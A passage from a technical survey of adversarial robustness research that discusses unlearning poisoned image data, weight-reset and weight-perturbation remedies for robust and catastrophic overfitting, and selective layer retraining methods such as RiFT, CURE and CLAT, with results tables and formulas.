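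To test corrective unlearning, Newatia and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images. RELOAD restored high accuracy on images with the trigger whatever share of the poisoned images was known, even when it was only ten. Most other methods struggled when few were known. On CIFAR-100, an older method did better than RELOAD but needed much more computation.

The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because the last step of RELOAD trains on the remaining data, which still contain 90 poisoned images, and the experiments of Goel and colleagues suggest that the backdoor should return. A partly reset network may relearn the trigger less readily during fine-tuning than a network trained from scratch. The tests may also have been easier. Newatia and colleagues recreated the earlier tests in a version of the problem where the known bad examples are corrected and returned to the training set, which provides more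 information than removing them.

RELOAD's ability to work without the bad examples matters less here than it does for privacy, because a company that finds poisoned images can keep them for as long as it likes. RELOAD contributes to corrective unlearning by combining a reset with retraining, instead of only dampening parameters, and it apparently avoids the large loss of accuracy. Newatia and colleagues measured accuracy, resistance to membership inference and the removal of backdoors, but not robustness to adversarial examples. Researchers could measure this with little extra work by training a network with wrong labels and running AutoAttack before and after the correction. If Sanyal and colleagues are right, the correction should make an ordinary network somewhat harder to attack, but still far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

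## Does resetting or penalising weights stop robust overfitting?

Early stopping requires no extra training and avoids most of the damage from robust overfitting, so a method that changes the weights is worth using only if it beats an early-stopped network. Comparing it with a network trained to the end overstates its benefit. Several methods do beat early stopping, but it is harder to tell whether they work by undoing memorisation, because most don't identify the weights responsible for it.

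### Random forgetting

Ramkumar and colleagues call their method FOMO, for "Forget to Mitigate Overfitting". They train a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and the first 105 are ordinary adversarial training. The learning rate drops at epoch 100, so the method starts at about the point where robust overfitting usually sets in. From then on they repeat a cycle every five epochs:

1. Blend the current weights θ into a second copy of the network, the "stable model", whose weights are φ.
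2. Pick 3.5% of the weights in the last two of the network's four blocks at random, and replace them with fresh random values.
3. Train on adversarial examples for another five epochs, with a penalty for predictions that differ from the stable model's.

In symbols, the first two steps are

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow M\odot\theta + (1-M)\odot\theta_{\text{random}}$$

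where M is a mask with 0 for the weights to reset and 1 for all the others. The loss in the third step is

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\phi(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)$$

Ramkumar and colleagues classify test images with the stable model rather than the network they trained. They never train the stable model or reset its weights.

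Over 19 cycles, about half the weights in the last two blocks (1 − 0.965¹⁹ = 49%) go back to random values at least once. The published pseudocode updates the stable model only once per cycle, which would leave it with 98% of its starting weights, so the actual code presumably updates it much more often.

Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training reached 47.7% accuracy at its best epoch and fell to 42.6% by the last. With FOMO, accuracy fell only from 51.4% to 51.3%, so its final network beat the best epoch of plain adversarial training by 3.6 points. FOMO's clean accuracy at the last epoch was 82.5%, compared with 84.0% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, FOMO raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch from 24.5% to 27.6%, again with almost no decline afterwards. FOMO also made the network fit its training images less closely, with robust training accuracy ending at 69% instead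 of 92%.

Ramkumar and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version (CIFAR-10) | PGD, best → last epoch | AutoAttack, best → last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.3% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 42.6% |
| With random resets | 52.3% → 48.9% | 47.7% → 44.6% |
| With resets and the stable model | 55.4% → 52.8% | 50.9% → 49.3% |
| With resets, the stable model and the penalty | 56.7% → 56.5% | 51.4% → 51.3% |

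Resetting alone recovered only two of the five points the network lost under AutoAttack, leaving it three points worse than early stopping. Resetting did not improve the best epoch, probably because that epoch came before the first reset. Most of the gain over early stopping came from the stable model, which is an average of the weights at many moments in training.

Averaging the weights isn't enough to stop robust overfitting either. In a separate comparison, a network with averaged weights and no resets peaked at 49.9% and then fell to 43.8%. So averaging seems to raise the peak, and the resets help keep the network near it.

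### Early and late layers

To choose where to reset, Ramkumar and colleagues reset half the parameters in one block at a time. Resets in the early blocks lowered robust accuracy on test images without reducing overfitting, while resets in the third and fourth blocks narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. They attribute this to memorisation in the later layers.

However, the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 contain more than nine-tenths of its parameters, so resetting half of the fourth block removes far more of what the network has learned than resetting half of the first. Resetting later blocks may limit overfitting simply because it changes more parameters. A fairer test would reset the same number of parameters in each block, or enough to cause the same immediate loss of training accuracy.

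The share of weights that is reset also has to suit the retraining schedule. Resetting a small share worked well with short periods of retraining, but the network needed longer to recover after large resets.

### Would chosen weights do better?

Ramkumar and colleagues picked weights at random because doing so is simple and takes little computation, so their success is not evidence that those particular weights caused the overfitting. They did not compare random resets with choosing the same number of weights by a measure of memorisation, and no published study of robust overfitting appears to have done so. Random resets disturb what the later layers have learned, useful or not, and the network keeps what it can relearn.

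A simple experiment could test whether it matters which weights are reset. One could rank the weights in the last two blocks by how much more they matter to the hardest training images than to the rest, as selective synaptic dampening does for poisoned images. One could then train two networks identically, except for resetting the top 3.5% of these weights every five epochs in one and a random 3.5% in the other. If both did equally well under AutoAttack, the benefit would come from resetting weights, not from how they were chosen.

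The nearest evidence comes from ordinary training. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* argues that repeated forgetting and retraining strengthens features that are useful under many different conditions, and reports that more targeted forgetting improved considerably on existing methods. This gives reason to expect that the choice of weights matters, but the networks were not exposed to adversarial attacks.

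### Adversarial weight perturbation

Resets change a few weights a great deal. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, instead change all the weights slightly, in the direction that does the most harm, and train the network to withstand it. Their method (AWP) adds a second attacker to adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

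Here v is the change to the weights, θ_l and v_l are the parts of θ and v that belong to layer l, and γ limits the size of the change. Each image has its own δ, but all images share one v.

The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output, so a fixed limit could be strict for one layer and loose for another. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 can move by at most 0.1.

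For each batch, Wu and colleagues first run ten steps of PGD on the images. They then take one gradient step on the weights to raise the loss on those attacked images, compute the usual training update at the shifted weights, and remove the shift. The extra step adds about 8% to training time.

AWP is a kind of penalty, because the loss at the shifted weights equals the ordinary loss plus the amount by which the shift raises it. Training therefore favours flat solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Wu and colleagues found that the loss around a network's weights was flat until the epoch with the best robust accuracy and became steeper as the network overfitted.

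On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, AWP raised accuracy under PGD from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best epoch and from 44.4% to 54.7% at the last epoch. On a larger WideResNet, AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch rose from 52.6% to 54.0%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Adding AWP to TRADES gave a larger gain, from 53.1% to 56.2%.

Wu and colleagues also compared changing the weights in the worst-case direction with changing them in a random one. Random changes barely raised the loss unless they were about as large as the weights. They gave almost no extra robustness at sizes up to γ = 0.3, and from 0.6 upwards they made the network worse. The direction therefore matters for small changes. But the worst-case direction raises the loss on a whole batch and changes weights in every layer, so the comparison does not identify weights that memorise particular images.

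Flatness isn't the whole explanation either. Of the methods Wu and colleagues tested, early stopping gave the flattest solution but not the most robust one. Vani, Tung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forget Sharpness* that, in ordinary training, flatter solutions aren't always more accurate on new data. They suggest that perturbing the weights is a form of forgetting that discards biases the model has picked up.

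### Perturbing weights only for some images

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested which images to use when choosing the adversarial weight perturbation. Robust overfitting disappeared when they used only images with a small loss, but it continued and robustness got worse when they used images with a large loss. A large perturbation also lowered the network's best robust accuracy, which they attribute to the network using capacity to resist changes to its weights.

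Their version therefore computes v only from images whose adversarial loss is below a threshold c:

$$v \leftarrow v + \nabla_v \sum_{i\,:\,L_i \le c} L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

The method rescales v to the allowed size after each step and takes up to ten steps, stopping early if every image's loss has risen above c. With c = 0 it is plain adversarial training, and with no threshold it is close to AWP. Early in training, few images have a loss below c, so the method mostly leaves the weights alone.

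On CIFAR-10 they set the threshold c to 1.7. It covers many images that the network has only begun to fit, as does the similar threshold in the same group's work on small-loss images, so the finding does not rule out hard images as the cause.

On a WideResNet, the restricted version beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD (62.9% compared with 58.6%) but by only one point under AutoAttack (54.6% compared with 53.6%), so most of the apparent improvement came from PGD being a weaker attack. Clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attack, was also higher (86.9% compared with 85.7%). Yu and colleagues do not report training times, but each step on the weights needs about as much computation as one step of PGD, so ten of them could nearly double the computation per update.

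### Adaptive weight decay

Ordinary weight decay has a constant strength, λ, and did not match early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, argue that the constant strength is the problem. The network overfits late in training if λ is small, but a λ large enough to prevent this also stops the network from fitting the training data well.

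They recalculate the strength at every step t:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|}{\|\theta_t\|}$$

where λ_awd is a constant that they tune once. The decay changes the weights by λ_t‖θ_t‖ times the learning rate, so its size is always the same fraction of the gradient step. With λ_awd = 0.022, a gradient of length 0.5 and weights of length 10, λ_t is 0.0011, and the pull towards zero is 2.2% as strong as the gradient. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, so does the pull. The researchers smooth λ_t slightly from step to step, and the calculation adds almost nothing to training time.

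They compared this with the best constant strength they could find, using early stopping in both cases. These are their results for a WideResNet under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | AutoAttack, constant → adaptive | Clean accuracy, constant → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% → 50.0% | 84.3% → 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5% → 27.2% | 60.2% → 61.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 16.7% → 19.7% | 47.9% → 48.5% |

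Defences rarely improve both kinds of accuracy, but the five-point gain on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both got about 52% from plain adversarial training with early stopping, more than the adaptive method reached here, though they used a somewhat deeper WideResNet and different training schedules and attacks. The adaptive method reached 54.0% on CIFAR-10 with a slightly deeper network and an added optimiser that seeks flat solutions.

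Ghiasi and colleagues also tested the method on wrong labels, without any attacks. They chose one adaptive and one constant weight decay setting that both gave about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. When they changed 20% of the training labels at random, the adaptive version was about four points more accurate on test images. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was about two points. They suggest that mislabelled images produce large gradients late in training, which strengthens the decay when the network would otherwise memorise them.

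The same penalty reduced the damage from both wrong labels and robust overfitting, as one would expect if both involve memorisation. But it acts on every weight in proportion to its size, so it may just generally limit how closely a network fits its data, which could help in both cases even without a shared cause. Ghiasi and colleagues did not combine wrong labels with adversarial training, which would have tested the link more directly.

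### Gains over early stopping

The table compares each method with an early-stopped network from the same study, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The first three rows come from tests by Ramkumar and colleagues, and the next two from tests by Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Network | Early stopping alone | With the method | Gain in points | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
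| Random forgetting (FOMO) | ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 51.4% | 3.7 | 3% |
| AWP | ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 50.3% | 2.6 | 8% |
| Weight averaging alone | ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 49.9% | 2.2 | Under 1% |
| AWP restricted to small-loss images | WideResNet | 52.2% | 54.6% | 2.4 | Not reported |
| AWP | WideResNet | 52.2% | 53.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Adaptive weight decay | WideResNet | 45.2% | 50.0% | 4.8 | Almost none |

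Weight averaging does well for a method that adds little computation, and a later comparison makes it look better still. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists benchmark results for a ResNet-18 trained with multi-step attacks, with the epoch chosen by validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.5% with averaged weights and 44.3% without; on CIFAR-100, it was 26.9% with and 21.4% without. The results with averaging are close to FOMO's, although the training recipes were different. Any new method for resetting or perturbing weights should have to beat an averaged network as well as an early-stopped one.

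Other methods remove the late decline without singling out any weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) introduces a way of reweighting the path the weights take through training, and networks trained this way lost no AutoAttack accuracy between the best epoch and the last. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) changes what the attacker tries to maximise during training. This also removed the decline, but at the best epoch the network was only about as robust as those from standard methods. Because such different changes all stop robust overfitting, a method's success in stopping it is weak evidence for any one theory of its cause.

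### Catastrophic overfitting and the early layers

The evidence that particular weights are responsible is stronger for catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses a single-step attack. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They made small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time before, during and after the collapse, and measured how much the loss changed.

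Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive than the later ones. As robustness began to fall, the early layers became sensitive first. By the end they were the most distorted, and the later layers had changed much less. The largest singular values of the early layers' weights, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues then removed weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Removing the smallest weights had almost no effect. Removing the largest 10% cut accuracy under the single-step attack by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Doing the same to the last few layers had less effect.

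They conclude that the network had learned to rely on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which depend on certain large weights in the early layers. These shortcuts defeat the single-step attack used in training, so the network can reach a low training loss without becoming robust to stronger attacks.

However, as Lin and colleagues removed more weights at random from the same layers, accuracy under the single-step attack also fell, from 26% to 6%, and accuracy under PGD rose slightly. The large weights matter more than the small ones, but the shortcut is evidently easy to break. Accuracy of 2.65% under PGD is hardly robust, so removing the shortcut did not make the network robust.

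Their remedy, layer-aware weight perturbation (LAP), tries to stop the shortcuts from forming. It resembles AWP, but the size of the change depends on the layer:

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln (L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

where l is the number of the layer, L is the number of layers, and β sets the overall size. With 17 layers and β = 0.05, the first layer moves by 5% of the size of its weights, the fifth by 0.8% and the last by 0.03%. Unlike AWP, LAP does not remove the shift after each update, so the changes accumulate and keep disrupting any shortcut. LAP also computes the changes to the image and the weights from the same gradient, so an epoch takes 11.8 seconds instead of 11.0. Ten-step PGD takes 59.1.

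The table shows the results at 16/255, taken from the last epoch without early stopping.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack only | 73.7% | 0.0% |
| With AWP | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| With AWP, keeping the changes to the weights | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| With LAP, but in a random direction | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| With LAP | 64.8% | 15.7% |
| Ten-step PGD, for comparison | 67.6% | 22.0% |

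Random and targeted changes to the same layers both prevented the collapse, though choosing the direction of the changes added 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 11 points of clean accuracy. Preventing the collapse seems to depend more on disturbing the weights persistently, mostly in the early layers, than on knowing precisely which weights are at fault.

LAP does not work against every kind of attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested it against attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The robust accuracy of the network trained with LAP fell to 0.0%, while the paper's own method reached 63.0%. Adding AWP to that method raised its robust accuracy to 65.2% but required more computation.

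### Outlier weights and drift

More recent studies disagree about how local the problem is. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, with the single-step attack acting as a weak trigger. They found that collapsed networks contain outliers, weights far from the average size for their layer, and designed a penalty that affects almost nothing else:

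$$\sum_{l}\sum_{w\in W_l} \exp\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l}-10\right)|w-\bar w_l|$$

where W_l is the set of weights in layer l and w̄_l is their average absolute value. If a weight differs from that average by twice its value, the exponential factor is 0.0003. If it differs by 15 times, the factor is 148.

At 16/255, this penalty prevented the collapse in all three runs, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.7%. LAP reached the same accuracy with the same single-step attack, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower than the penalty's 74.8%, though the training schedules differed. Ordinary weight decay did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers to a maximum size prevented it only some of the time. These results support the idea that extreme weights contribute to the collapse.

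Zhao and colleagues also tried repairing networks that had already collapsed. In one version, they reset the early layers to random values and trained the whole network on clean images for one epoch before returning to adversarial training. If the shortcut were confined to the early layers, this should have worked better than the same fine-tuning without a reset. But final accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same, at 15.3% with the reset and 15.1% without it. Both versions stayed stable in three runs, although they warn that the collapse tends to return after such repairs.

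Pan's explanation involves no special weights. During single-step training, Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost about three-quarters of its robustness. Since the training loss is almost the same at both ends, minimising it does little to bring the weights back.

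The remedy replaces every weight with its running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added this reset to a fast training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. AutoAttack accuracy with the reset averaged 50.5%, about the same as multi-step training with averaged weights, and a run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for multi-step training. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.2%, but no reset occurred, so that result is due to the underlying training method.

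In a control experiment, Pan reset one run at epoch 18 regardless of validation accuracy. That run finished at 50.0%, compared with 50.6% when the drop in accuracy triggered the reset. Timing still mattered. With a threshold of 10 points, the first reset in the same run came one epoch later, when the average had already drifted, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

Four runs without a collapse are too few to show that the method is reliable, and Pan calculates that the true failure rate could be as high as 53%. In one case the underlying method lost robustness on test images while validation accuracy stayed high, which would not have triggered a reset. The reset also fails with the simplest form of single-step training, because the average then drifts with the weights.

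## Can retraining only some layers improve both robustness and clean accuracy?

An adversarially trained network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than a normally trained one. Random forgetting and the other remedies for robust overfitting mostly don't narrow that gap. Several groups have tried to narrow it by retraining a few layers or weights and freezing the rest. How much this can help depends on why robustness and clean accuracy conflict.

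### Natural error and boundary error

The paper that introduced TRADES, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across a nearby class boundary, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was 41.5%.

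Both errors in the formula could be zero, so it doesn't imply a conflict. A conflict appears if moving the boundary away from some images pushes it past others. The two terms of the TRADES loss correspond to the two kinds of error. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the boundary term pulls the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version together even when the clean prediction is wrong, which can only make the mistake more stable.

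### Does the conflict come from the data or the training?

Tsipras and colleagues place the conflict in the data. For their model of one reliable feature and many weak ones, they proved that every classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

where p is the chance that the reliable feature matches the label. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the weak features really do predict the label and the attacker really can reverse them. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training produced a robust classifier when they gave it only the features most closely correlated with the label. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

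A second possible cause is a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the trade-off to what a model can learn from a limited training set. It proves that the trade-off disappears in linear regression without noise under robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled examples and a robust model then trains on all the data. The experiments of Tsipras and colleagues seem to conflict with this explanation. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and began to lower it only as the training set grew. But both patterns can occur in one setting. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* describes related work in which, for small perturbation budgets, the gap in clean accuracy first grows as data is added, then shrinks, and disappears with unlimited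 data.

Finally, training may fail to find the best weights. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy could reach 95% on both. This is the cause that selective retraining can address, since it adds no data and doesn't change the attacker. Improving both accuracies at once shows only that the original network had not reached the best trade-off available, so it doesn't refute the theorem.

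### Rare images help clean accuracy but not robustness

In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) connect the trade-off to memorisation. They counted a CIFAR-100 training image as rare if its score on Feldman and Zhang's measure was above 0.15. About 40% of the training set was above this threshold. They counted a test image as rare if networks trained without one of those rare training images were much less likely to classify it correctly.

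Xu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 epochs. It correctly classified nearly all the rare training images, and about 80% of them under attack. On the rare test images, clean accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but accuracy under PGD stayed at about 10% throughout training. Xu and colleagues think this is because robustness takes more examples to learn than clean accuracy does, and the training set has only one or a few examples of each kind of rare image.

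Rare images also harmed the network's performance on typical ones:

| Training set (ResNet-18, CIFAR-100) | Clean accuracy on typical test images | Accuracy under PGD on typical test images |
|---|---|---|
| Typical images only | 92% | 52% |
| Typical images and all rare ones | 85% | 44% |

Training on the larger set gave worse results on both measures, which did not happen in ordinary training. But these figures come from the end of training, so part of the difference may be due to robust overfitting that early stopping would avoid.

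Xu and colleagues blame rare images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that memorises the plate's features will have trouble telling apples from plates. To support this, they report that a measure of how far apart the classes are inside the network fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the rare images. But their printed formula is for cosine similarity, which falls when classes move further apart, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

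Their remedy, Benign Adversarial Training, is meant to fit the useful rare images without fitting the harmful ones. They report higher clean accuracy than PGD training at its most robust point, with comparable robustness. This method restricts which images the network fits but lets all the weights change, whereas the methods below restrict which weights change.

### Robust critical fine-tuning

*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* starts from the idea that some layers of a robust network could change a good deal without making the network easier to attack. Its method, RiFT, finds the layer where changes should harm robustness least and retrains it on clean images.

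To find that layer, RiFT gives each one a score called module robust criticality, where a module is a single layer:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_l=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_l\|\,\le\,0.1\,\|\theta_l\|} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_l)-R(\theta)$$

R is the average loss on attacked images, θ_l denotes the weights of layer l, and Δθ_l is a change to those weights alone. The score is the largest increase in R that can result from changing the layer's weights by up to a tenth of their norm. It resembles adversarial weight perturbation, but it is applied to one layer at a time and used for measurement rather than training.

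Searching for the worst change to the weights and to every image at the same time would be slow. RiFT therefore attacks the training images once, with ten steps of PGD, and keeps the attacked images. It then freezes every layer except one and takes repeated gradient steps on that layer to raise the loss, pulling the weights back whenever they pass the limit.

The scores vary enormously between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of the four blocks raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. The worst change to a layer in the fourth block raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, nearly all that the network had.

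RiFT retrains the lowest-scoring layer for ten epochs on clean images with everything else frozen. It then mixes the old weights with the new:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If a weight was 0.50 before retraining and 0.60 after, α = 0.7 gives 0.57. The researchers chose the α with the highest clean accuracy among those that kept robust accuracy within 0.1 points of the original. The chosen α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

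A theorem in the paper states that retraining a layer within the limit cannot raise the adversarial loss by more than the layer's score. This follows from the definition of the score, which is the maximum increase over all changes within the limit. The theorem offers little protection in practice, because RiFT estimates the score with fixed attacks and does not limit the retraining. The check on robust accuracy when choosing α protects the network instead.

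The researchers also retrained other parts of the same ResNet-18 on clean images:

| Layers retrained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Retraining raised clean accuracy by about two points whichever layers were chosen. The choice changed robustness by about one point, but that comparison looks uneven. The rule for α ensures that retraining the least critical layer leaves robustness within 0.1 points of the original, while the other versions lost about a point, so they evidently did not follow the same rule. The paper also makes a fairer comparison by plotting the versions along the path between the old and new weights, and reports that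 robustness was preserved only when the least critical layer was retrained.

The most critical layer lost only 1.2 points, although it would have lost 53 under the worst possible change. Retraining on clean images evidently moves the weights in a much less harmful direction than the worst-case one used to compute the score, so the score is a poor predictor of how much damage retraining will do. It is also unreliable for groups of layers, as the fifth row shows, because RiFT measures each layer while keeping the others fixed.

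### CURE

In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) select individual weights in every layer instead of whole layers. Zonooz and Arani also worked on random forgetting, which has much in common with this method.

In their first experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, reset some of its four blocks, and trained only those blocks on attacked images. Training the first block alone lowered accuracy, while training the second and third gave higher clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training and reduced robust overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that adversarially retraining the early layers is what makes a network robust.

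Their method, CURE, also starts from a network trained on clean images. At each step it gives every weight w a score, called robust gradient prominence:

$$\mathrm{RGP}(w)=\alpha\left\|\frac{\partial L(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial w}\right\|+(1-\alpha)\left\|\frac{\partial L(x_{\text{adv}})}{\partial w}\right\|$$

In this formula, α sets how much the clean images count. In each layer, CURE freezes the lowest-scoring weights for that step ("conserve") and trains the others on a TRADES-style loss ("update"). For "revise", it keeps a slow running average of the weights and penalises predictions that differ from those of the averaged model, much as random forgetting does with its stable model.

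When α is 0.1, the value for ResNet-18, a weight with a clean gradient of 0.5 and an adversarial gradient of 0.1 scores 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. A weight with a clean gradient of 0.1 and an adversarial gradient of 0.4 scores 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37, so CURE is more likely to update it. The score ignores the signs of the gradients. If the clean gradient is 0.4 and the adversarial gradient is −0.4, the weight scores 0.4 and gets an update, although any change that helps on one kind of image hurts on the other.

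"Selective" is also a generous description, since CURE freezes only 30% of the weights in a ResNet-18 at each step. Those weights have the smallest gradients and would have moved little anyway. This may be why the score has a modest effect by itself:

| Version (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 82.4% | 48.4% |
| Gradient score only | 81.3% | 49.1% |
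| Running average only | 83.3% | 47.4% |
| Both | 86.8% | 49.7% |

Each part alone raised one kind of accuracy and lowered the other. Together they improved both, with clean accuracy rising by more than four points, far more than one would expect from the separate results. Gowda and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the parts but don't explain how it arises, and they don't compare the score with that from freezing a random 30% of the weights.

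CURE's results also depend on the network it starts from. A shorter version, which replaces the full training on clean data with a brief warm-up, reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% under AutoAttack, barely ahead of TRADES. But starting TRADES from a network trained on clean data lowered its clean accuracy to 80.9%, so that starting point is not enough by itself.

The settings also let the user trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse. When Gowda and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 0.5, clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.5%, and accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 54.9% to 53.7%.

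### CLAT

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, retrain only the layers they judge to rely most on non-robust features. They measure how much an attack changes each layer's output, then divide by the change in the output of the layer before:

$$W_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|_2\right], \qquad C_i=\frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}$$

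where F_i(x) is the output of layer i, N_i is the number of values in it, and C_i is the layer's criticality. If an attack changes the outputs of three successive layers by 0.02, 0.06 and 0.03, the middle layer has a criticality of 3 and the last one 0.5. The middle layer amplified the attack and the last one dampened it. To save time, Gopal and colleagues use a single PGD attack on the network's final output for all layers, so the scores take only two passes through the network. Ten training images are enough to give nearly the same ranking as a hundred.

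CLAT usually begins after 50 epochs of adversarial training. It selects about 5% of the layers, which means one layer in a ResNet-18, and freezes the others. It then minimises

$$L(F(x),y)+\lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\sum_{i\in S}\|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|_2$$

where S is the set of selected layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to the one that Madaan and colleagues use on vulnerable features. The other term is the loss on clean images, which may explain some of the gain in clean accuracy. Every ten epochs CLAT recalculates the scores and selects again.

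Gopal and colleagues tested other ways of selecting the layers. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Layers retrained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All, by plain adversarial training | 81.4% | 46.2% |
| Most critical, selected again every ten epochs | 83.8% | 49.5% |
| Most critical at the start, then fixed | Not reported | 46.1% |
| Least critical | 82.3% | 47.1% |
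| Random | 79.0% | 40.3% |

Retraining the most critical layers worked best, as the theory predicts. But retraining the least critical layers also beat plain adversarial training, so some of the benefit comes from the new loss and not from the choice of layer. Retraining random layers did nearly seven points worse than retraining the least critical ones. This is odd, because a random selection should include both high-scoring and low-scoring layers and so land somewhere between the two extremes. Perhaps the random version differed in some other way, for example by switching layers too abruptly.

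Gopal and colleagues argue that criticality is a property of the architecture, because layers rank similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ranking still changes during training. In a ResNet-18, the most critical layer was layer 11 at epochs 70 and 80 and layer 4 at epoch 90, as one would expect if CLAT makes the selected layer less critical.

### I-Guard

*I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applies the idea to text. The attacker rewrites words phonetically or in "leet", which replaces letters with similar-looking characters. The targets are BERT, a widely used language model for classifying text, and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

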